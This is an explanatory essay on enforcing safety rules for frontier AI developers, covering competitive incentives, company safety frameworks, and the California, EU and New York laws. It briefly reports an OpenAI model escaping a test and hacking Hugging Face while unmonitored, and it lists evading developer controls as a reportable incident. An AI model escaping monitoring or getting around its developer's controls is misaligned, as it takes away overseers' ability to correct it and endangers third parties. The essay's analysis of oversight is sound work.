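# Enforceable safety rules for AI developers: can profit be kept within mandatory requirements?

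## How a developer's gain can become the public's risk

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computing power they use in training. They earn money from models that write software, help with research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the developers themselves warn that later models might escape human control. The leading companies began writing their own rules for these dangers in 2023, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union began to make parts of such rules compulsory in 2025. Both efforts respond to an old problem in economics, that a company can profit from a risk other people bear.

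### Externalities

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. In the textbook case, a factory owner profits while dumping waste into a river, and fishermen downstream lose their catch. Because the owner doesn't have to pay for the lost fish, he pollutes more than he otherwise would, even if he wishes the fishermen no harm. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*, arguing that society needs guardrails to keep the pursuit of innovation from imposing excessive costs of this kind. Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

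The cost that a frontier developer puts on others is for the most part a risk, a small chance of a very large accident. An invented example gives the size of the problem. A developer with yearly revenue of $30 billion has a new model ready, with two months of safety testing still to do. If it skips the tests and releases the model two months early, it gains $500 million. Skipping them also adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the damage:

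0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

Society as a whole therefore loses $500 million, on average, from the early release. The company gains $500 million if it bears none of the harm. If it had to bear a share *s* of the harm, its expected profit would be $500 million − *s* × $1 billion, so early release would be profitable as long as *s* was less than half.

In ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, the extra accident never happens. A manager who released early can then point to higher sales, while one who waited would have only a late product to show. People in the company can make the wrong decision without being reckless or even careless about human life, just by relying on the figures in front of them.

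The example leaves out two effects. Customers benefit from having the model two months sooner, which makes the early release better for society than the calculation suggests. But some of the $500 million may be business taken from a rival, which is not a gain to society.

### What competition adds

Suppose, still with invented figures, that two such developers compete and that everything one gains by releasing early comes from the other's sales.

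| What they do | Developer A | Developer B | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A releases early | +$500 million | −$500 million | $1 billion |
| Only B releases early | −$500 million | +$500 million | $1 billion |
| Both release early | 0 | 0 | $2 billion |

Whatever B does, A is $500 million better off releasing early than waiting, and the same holds for B. So both release early and neither earns anything by it, while everyone else faces an expected loss of $2 billion. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves both worse off, except that here the companies finish where they started and the loss falls on outsiders. A rule that made both wait would cost neither company anything, whereas a company that waited alone would lose $500 million.

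Competition also discourages safety work because the developer pays for it upfront, while rivals can use much of what it learns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists both the upfront cost and these spillovers among the reasons AI companies spend too little on safety research, along with a race for market share that the companies treat as a matter of survival. Trout works for a firm that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in this diagnosis, but the costs are real. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then introduced monitoring that checks every token (roughly, every word) its most capable models process. The monitoring takes about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival without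 such monitoring can use that computing power to train models or serve customers.

People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no company had solved how to control and monitor its models well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to a blog post cited in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

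Such statements deserve some caution. It is convenient for a company to believe that its rivals force it to act as it does, and calling for common rules places no limits on it until those rules are passed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the petition's wording. Still, the signatories were asking for limits on their own employers, and the table above shows why a developer might sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone.

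### Three questions for any rule

A rule keeps the developer in the example from releasing early only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the rule demand anything that the company would not do anyway? A duty to publish a safety plan changes little if the company may write whatever plan suits its release date.
2. Does anyone find the breach? Skipped tests leave few traces outside the company.
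3. Does a breach cost the company more than it earns? The developer will compare $500 million with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

A safety rule fails if nobody imposes its fines, however severe, or if it requires nothing of developers, however strict the inspections. The voluntary promises of 2023 and after, which came before any statute, are a good first case.

### Promises from 2023 onwards

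In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. Two months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first well-known safety framework (a company's written account of how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models). The policy made if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of ability, for example in the biology needed for weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place before continuing.

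Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its policy and governments would later write it into law. This partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as Anthropic (2026) recalled in its review of the policy. The new statutes in California, New York and Europe drew on the same ideas. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments to publish such frameworks.

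Critics doubted from the start that promises would hold. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step, but judged it unlikely to be enough without licences or a public authority that could identify and punish violations. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) described self-regulation's weaknesses after a year and a half of experience. Each company chose its own danger thresholds, so one could halt a model that another would have released. Meta required safeguards only once a model had every ability that a given threat needed, while OpenAI and Anthropic might act when it had only some of them. Each company also judged its own compliance. At Google DeepMind, an internal council reviewed how the company applied its framework. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the usual document on its abilities and limits, despite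 a public commitment to report them, no outside body had the power to demand one.

The frameworks did best on the first of the three questions. Anthropic's policy required costly work, and the company built new filters against weapons-related requests to comply with it. Whether outsiders discovered a breach depended largely on what the company chose to reveal. A developer that broke its own framework risked embarrassment, and it could avoid even some of that by changing the text first.

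### How OpenAI changed its framework

In April 2025, OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which it had first published in December 2023. Until then, the company had said it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version left room for releasing even a model of "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. But the clause still made OpenAI's caution depend on its least cautious competitor, which is the mechanism shown in the table above.

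Specialists disagreed about the revision as a whole. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it and saw improvements. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credited the revision with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together and better coverage of models that OpenAI uses internally. But it also said that the revision was not much of a commitment, because it didn't state how certain the company had to be that a safeguard worked.

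In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European law. Its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and covered practices that go beyond the law. In August, after the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of the text no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin reported that the escaped model had run without monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, sets out early guidelines for the evidence that developers should assemble before they continue such training. The company wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them.

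By November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were asking all developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. They argued that only shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said that a further pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they had named no one to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the limits. The proposal would therefore fail on detection and penalties, whatever limits the companies agreed on.

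### How Anthropic changed its framework

Anthropic had reserved a similar freedom by March 2025. A footnote in version 2.1 of its policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or approached a danger threshold without adequate protections. Ayobami singled out this footnote as worrisome. In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its security standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company explained that few employees could steal a model and that this danger came mainly from misuse by many users. It put the safeguards for such models into force the same month.

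The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as the policy's most significant rewrite so far. Under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

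Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards the old policy implied for later models; the research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". These reasons are serious, but they come from the company itself, and it changed the policy before the harder commitments fell due, so nobody can know whether it would have kept them.

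What remains of the pause appears in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could take over its researchers' work or dramatically speed up AI progress, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay as long as it takes to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
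- If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, the case that matters most to the argument about competition. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances too.

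Readers disagree about how much the company gave up. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter insisted that Anthropic's staff had never presented the original policy as depending on what rivals did, and that its text read as unconditional. The 2025 footnote is evidence against that reading of the later versions, though a footnote is an odd place for so large an exception. The new policy is stricter in some respects, requiring regular public risk reports and, in certain cases, outside review of them. These additions make a breach easier to discover, but they don't make it more expensive for the company.

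The developer in the example could promise to finish its two months of testing, then withdraw the promise a week before release. It would lose some credibility but keep the $500 million. Anthropic itself concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough.

### The case that markets already reward safety

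This may understate what companies stand to lose. Business customers do not want a supplier whose product leaks their data or damages their systems, and skilled engineers can leave an employer they think dangerous. In the example, an accident with a 1% probability would have to cost the company itself $50 billion, or about twenty months of revenue, to make early release unprofitable. A company worth several hundred billion dollars could well lose that much of its value after being blamed for a catastrophe. Companies' past conduct offers some support for this argument. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards of May 2025 on its own and, by its own account, at reasonable cost, and some other companies then introduced comparable filters.

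Trout finds that market forces already give companies a good reason to prevent accidents that harm their customers, but much less reason to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. People who never bought the model cannot take their business elsewhere. After an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the public would also distrust the whole industry, so the company at fault would bear only part of the damage to reputation. Trout adds that founders of young companies tend towards overconfidence, and the prospect of losing $50 billion will not deter a founder who mistakes a 1% risk for a 0.1% risk.

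Rules can also do more harm than good. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn that it could stifle innovation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. In the example, a small change in the risk would reverse the result. If skipping the tests added a 0.3% chance of the accident, the expected harm would be $300 million, and a rule that forced the company to wait would leave society $200 million worse off, even before counting what customers lose by the delay.

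Nobody can currently measure such a probability that precisely. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial to settle the question. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. A public authority setting the length of the developer's delay would face the same uncertainty and would know less about the model than the company does.

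## What the law now requires of frontier AI developers

An authority that knows less about a model than its developer does can still regulate the developer, but the gap in knowledge affects what kind of rule it can sensibly write. Scholars of regulation distinguish three kinds:

- A prescriptive rule tells a company what to do. A building code that requires sprinklers on every floor is one. For the developer in the example, such a rule might be: test every new model for two months before release.
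- A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the company, as a limit on a factory's emissions does. The developer might have to keep the added chance of a catastrophe below 0.1%.
- A management-based rule obliges a company to write its own safety plan and follow it. American meat plants, for instance, have to identify the points at which contamination can get into their products, choose controls for each point and keep records. The developer would have to write down how it tests its models, then test them that way.

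*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, argues that governments should use management-based rules, which make firms do the planning, where firms differ and the harm is hard to measure. Firms are better placed to plan because they know their own operations best. Prescriptive rules suit industries whose firms are so alike that one measure fits them all, and performance-based rules suit harms that an authority can measure. Frontier AI clearly poses a harm that is hard to measure, since no test can directly detect a 1% chance of catastrophe. The condition that firms differ fits less well, because a handful of companies build rather similar models by rather similar methods. Some uniform requirements would therefore be feasible, but legislators have relied mostly on management-based rules.

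### California

California's SB 53 was the first law in the United States to regulate frontier developers specifically. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

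The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

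A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from models used only internally. The statute does not specify the thresholds or how long any test must last, so a company whose framework provides for two weeks of testing complies by testing for two weeks.

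If the example developer's framework provides for two months of tests, skipping them is now illegal. But the developer can change the framework first. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, and the statute sets no standard for judging the justification. So the company could still withdraw its promise a week before release, as it could when the promise was voluntary, and the public might not see the explanation until the model was already on sale. Hiding the change would be harder, because by the day of release a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law also prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

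Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft of them, that leads to death or injury;
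- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most of this list applies only after someone has been harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft under these definitions. The incidents of 2026 showed how narrow the definitions are.

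SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks when they report a substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what it is doing about their reports. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other employees in California have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). An engineer outside the risk team therefore has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

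A large developer that violates the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The statute does not define a single violation, so skipping twenty tests might count as one violation or twenty. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so victims, rivals and campaign groups cannot enforce it if the attorney general declines to act. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including reporting incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

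### The European Union

The EU's AI Act catches more models. Its safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means, roughly, a risk of harm on a large scale that comes with the most capable models. According to Kodama and Chen, a developer falls under these duties if it has used 10²⁵ operations to train a model that it offers in the EU, a tenth of California's figure, unless the authorities grant a waiver. *Article 55* of the Act has required four things of such developers since August 2025:

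1. to test their models by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave;
2. to assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. to report serious incidents without undue delay;
4. to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail on the Act's requirements, and the European Commission accepts it as a way of demonstrating compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements and may receive more demands for information.

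The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), also lets each company write its own framework but limits what it may contain. For each main risk, the company must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and justify how it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case tests miss an ability or safeguards fail. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risk acceptable by these criteria. The framework as a whole must be at least state of the art. Every signatory must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, however likely it thinks they are.

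Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Outside evaluators must normally test each new frontier model too, and the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days with it. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They would therefore have to report a theft of model weights within five days even if nobody had misused the weights, a case that California's definition leaves out.

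Under these rules, the developer in the example could not avoid its obligations by rewriting its framework a week before release. It would have to explain to the AI Office how it knew the risk was acceptable without the missing tests. If its rivals routinely ran such tests, its shorter testing programme would probably fall below the state of the art. But the developer first decides for itself what risk is acceptable, and it can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

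For the first year the Commission could do little to a company that ignored all this. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers:

- Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code.
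- Under *Article 93*, it can request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
- Under *Article 101*, it can fine a company that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, or refused any of these requests, up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission set out its procedures that July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials may ask for every level of access that a company gives its own employees, including access to the weights, and may require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what they are examining. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a serious danger and a first examination indicates a breach of the Act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information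 on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers.

For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the highest European fine is $900 million, though whether that deters anyone depends on how likely they are to have to pay it. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, an exemption that lawyers were disputing within months.

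### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and the amendment replaced that test with California's definition. As in California, the main duties now fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties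 by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, and a later one at most $3 million.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report an incident, and Kodama and Chen note that their frameworks must be more detailed than in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, may turn out to be the larger difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar general power. If the department uses its power to set minimum standards for frameworks, it could make the law considerably stricter without another vote in the legislature.

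| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computing threshold (operations) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Standard for the company's plan | Ten topics, no minimum | At least the state of the art, for signatories of the Code | Similar to California, in more detail |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours |
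| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services |

### China and South Korea

China has relied more on registration and fixed tests. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. These performance-based rules can be so exact because they deal mainly with the content of a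 model's answers, such as banned political material or discrimination, which an examiner can read and mark. The risks of loss of control and help with weapons appeared mainly in non-binding guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 and its 2025 revision.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the Californian approach. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets further conditions set by government decree. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on what they have done. They are again largely free to choose their own measures. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at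 least the first year.

### How much the companies' plans promise

Where the law requires a company to follow its own plan, the plan's content determines how much the company must do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A firm commitment earned more than wording such as "we may consider". They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

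| Group of criteria | What a good framework contains | Median score | Score with the best existing provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | A search for known and unknown dangers, and an account of how each could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
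| Governance | Clear responsibility, internal audit and openness to outsiders | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic came first with 34% overall and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%. The Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best existing provisions would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

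The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry was bound to do badly against practices that other industries had developed over decades. They scored what the documents contained, so a careful company with a short framework could score worse than a careless one with a long framework. They could check whether a threshold existed but not whether it was sensible. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

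The finding about wording matters more for enforcement than the ranking does. Most of the frameworks used discretionary language for important decisions such as pausing development. A company that promised only to consider a pause doesn't break its framework by continuing development, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that it never considered one. Stelling and colleagues therefore thought the frameworks were more useful to the companies than to anyone trying to hold them to account.

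Making safety frameworks legally binding may even discourage developers from making promises in them. Suppose one developer's framework promises two months of tests and another's promises two weeks. If both stop after seven weeks, only the first has broken the law. Company lawyers will notice that promising less reduces legal risk. Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance in December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues scored its older voluntary policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. It is unclear whether such a split limits a company's legal duties in California, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policies also fit that definition.

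### Safety plans after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry has worked under demanding rules of this kind for more than thirty years. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, Occidental Petroleum's North Sea platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connected pipelines while Piper Alpha burned, and 167 men died.

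Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. Britain had regulated platforms largely through detailed prescriptive rules, and a government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before without noticing how badly its work permit system functioned. Cullen concluded that operators should have to find and control their own hazards, and that an authority should examine how they did it. He wanted this authority to be separate from the Department of Energy, which had been responsible for both safety and promoting oil production.

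Under regulations of 1992, an operator has to submit a safety case, a document in which it identifies whatever could cause a major accident and demonstrates that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It may not run the platform until the regulator has accepted the case, and it must then follow the procedures it has described. As in California, the operator writes the plan, but here the plan has to meet a legal standard, and the regulator decides whether it does.

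Britain has had no platform disaster on that scale since. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the industry had worked in the North Sea for about two decades before 1988 with only one such disaster, so thirty years without another could be partly luck. Oil and gas leaks are common enough to track statistically, and serious ones fell substantially after the reform. But operators were also replacing equipment and changing their working practices, so the decline can't all be credited to the safety case.

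Companies did not always follow their accepted plans. When inspectors examined nearly a hundred offshore installations between 2004 and 2007, they found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, although every installation had an accepted safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The danger had not been identified in the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

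American rules on toxic chemicals allow a better comparison, because only some states adopted them. Coglianese and Lazer discussed a Massachusetts law that required factories to plan how to use fewer of these chemicals, but not to carry out the plan. After 14 states had introduced planning rules, Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories across the country. She reported in 2007 that factories subject to the rules had cut their toxic releases by more than the others had. The effect faded after about six years.

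That result is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over easily to the developer in the example. A factory that studies its use of chemicals often finds that it has been wasting them, and then saves money by polluting less. Some safety planning at an AI company may also pay for itself, for instance by revealing a flaw that would have annoyed customers. But planning doesn't make a two-month delay profitable when early release is worth $500 million.

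### Easy plans and obsolete rules

The obvious objection to all these laws is that a company can write itself a safety plan that is easy to follow. xAI came close to doing this before SB 53. An early draft of its framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. SB 53 would now require a company to justify such a change to a published framework, but the justification would not have to be convincing.

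Defenders of management-based rules reply that a fixed rule would soon be obsolete, and the history of the voluntary frameworks supports them. OpenAI had to start rewriting its April 2025 Preparedness Framework after sixteen months. If a company that can change its own rules falls behind that quickly, a legislature would fall further behind. If a 2023 statute had prescribed particular tests of biological knowledge, companies would now have to run tests that their models pass easily. Even SB 53's computing threshold may become outdated, and legislators have told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to such definitions every year from 2027.

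The reply is convincing about tests and thresholds, which change with the technology, but less so about duties that would make sense for almost any model, such as keeping records of safety tests, giving outside evaluators a minimum of time, or finishing the planned tests before release. A law could prescribe those duties and leave the rest to the company's plan. It could also require a waiting period before a company weakens its framework, which would stop the developer in the example from changing its promise a week before release.

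The EU's "state of the art" standard also addresses both problems, because it rises as methods improve and no single company can lower it, though companies could still lower it together. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards might weaken collectively. If every developer cut its tests from two months to two weeks, two weeks might come to look like the state of the art.

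Britain's offshore regulator can resist such a slide because it judges each plan against what is reasonably practicable, regardless of what other operators do. Judging plans this way requires staff who understand the technology well enough to argue with the company. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers over AI models took effect.

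## How breaches are found: reporting, inspection, audit and whistleblowers

A unit of 36 people can't watch every test at every developer, so it relies on information from outside. Most of this comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure, write up the results and decide what to leave out. The developer in the example knows on the day of release whether it finished its two months of tests, but the regulator may never find out.

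Whether a fine deters anyone depends on how often the regulator discovers breaches. Suppose the developer gains $500 million by skipping the tests and risks a fine of $900 million, the highest in Europe for a company of its size. Skipping them is unprofitable only if the chance that the authority discovers and penalises the breach is above 500/900, or about 56%. That would be a high rate in any field. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light.

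Regulators learn of breaches through four main channels: the company's own reports, visits by officials, audits by outside firms, and employees who speak up.

### What companies report about themselves

Reporting costs an authority less than the other methods, and the new statutes rely on it heavily. Companies routinely report on their safety frameworks and test results, and the public can read most of these reports. Companies also submit notices of critical safety incidents, which normally go only to officials. The weakness of reporting is that the company decides what to write down.

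American employers have to keep logs of workplace injuries for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, written as testimony to Congress, gives this as a reason to distrust such logs. The plants had presumably started recording injuries that they used to leave out. Before then, the plants with the worst record-keeping had looked the safest because they reported so few of their injuries.

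AI developers can leave out more, because few outsiders would notice a missing test result. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which developers would publish safety reports with "appropriate redactions". In a commentary on the proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the developer would write the framework and the report and choose the redactions, on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan suggests a fixed list of contents for the report, a confidential, unredacted copy for the regulator, and someone to rule on disputed redactions.

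It is also hard to define which incidents must be reported. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later the United States still hadn't settled which attacks companies must report. Developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download can't see most of what happens afterwards, so they have little to report.

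Illinois, which passed its own frontier AI law in July 2026, will accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Outsiders may well notice a model that attacks their network, but they won't notice when two months of a developer's tests are missing.

### Inspections

Inspectors can look at things that a company would not have mentioned. It is hard to tell whether inspections improve safety, because inspectors tend to visit workplaces where accidents have just happened. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others, and their injury rates usually fall after a bad year even without an inspection.

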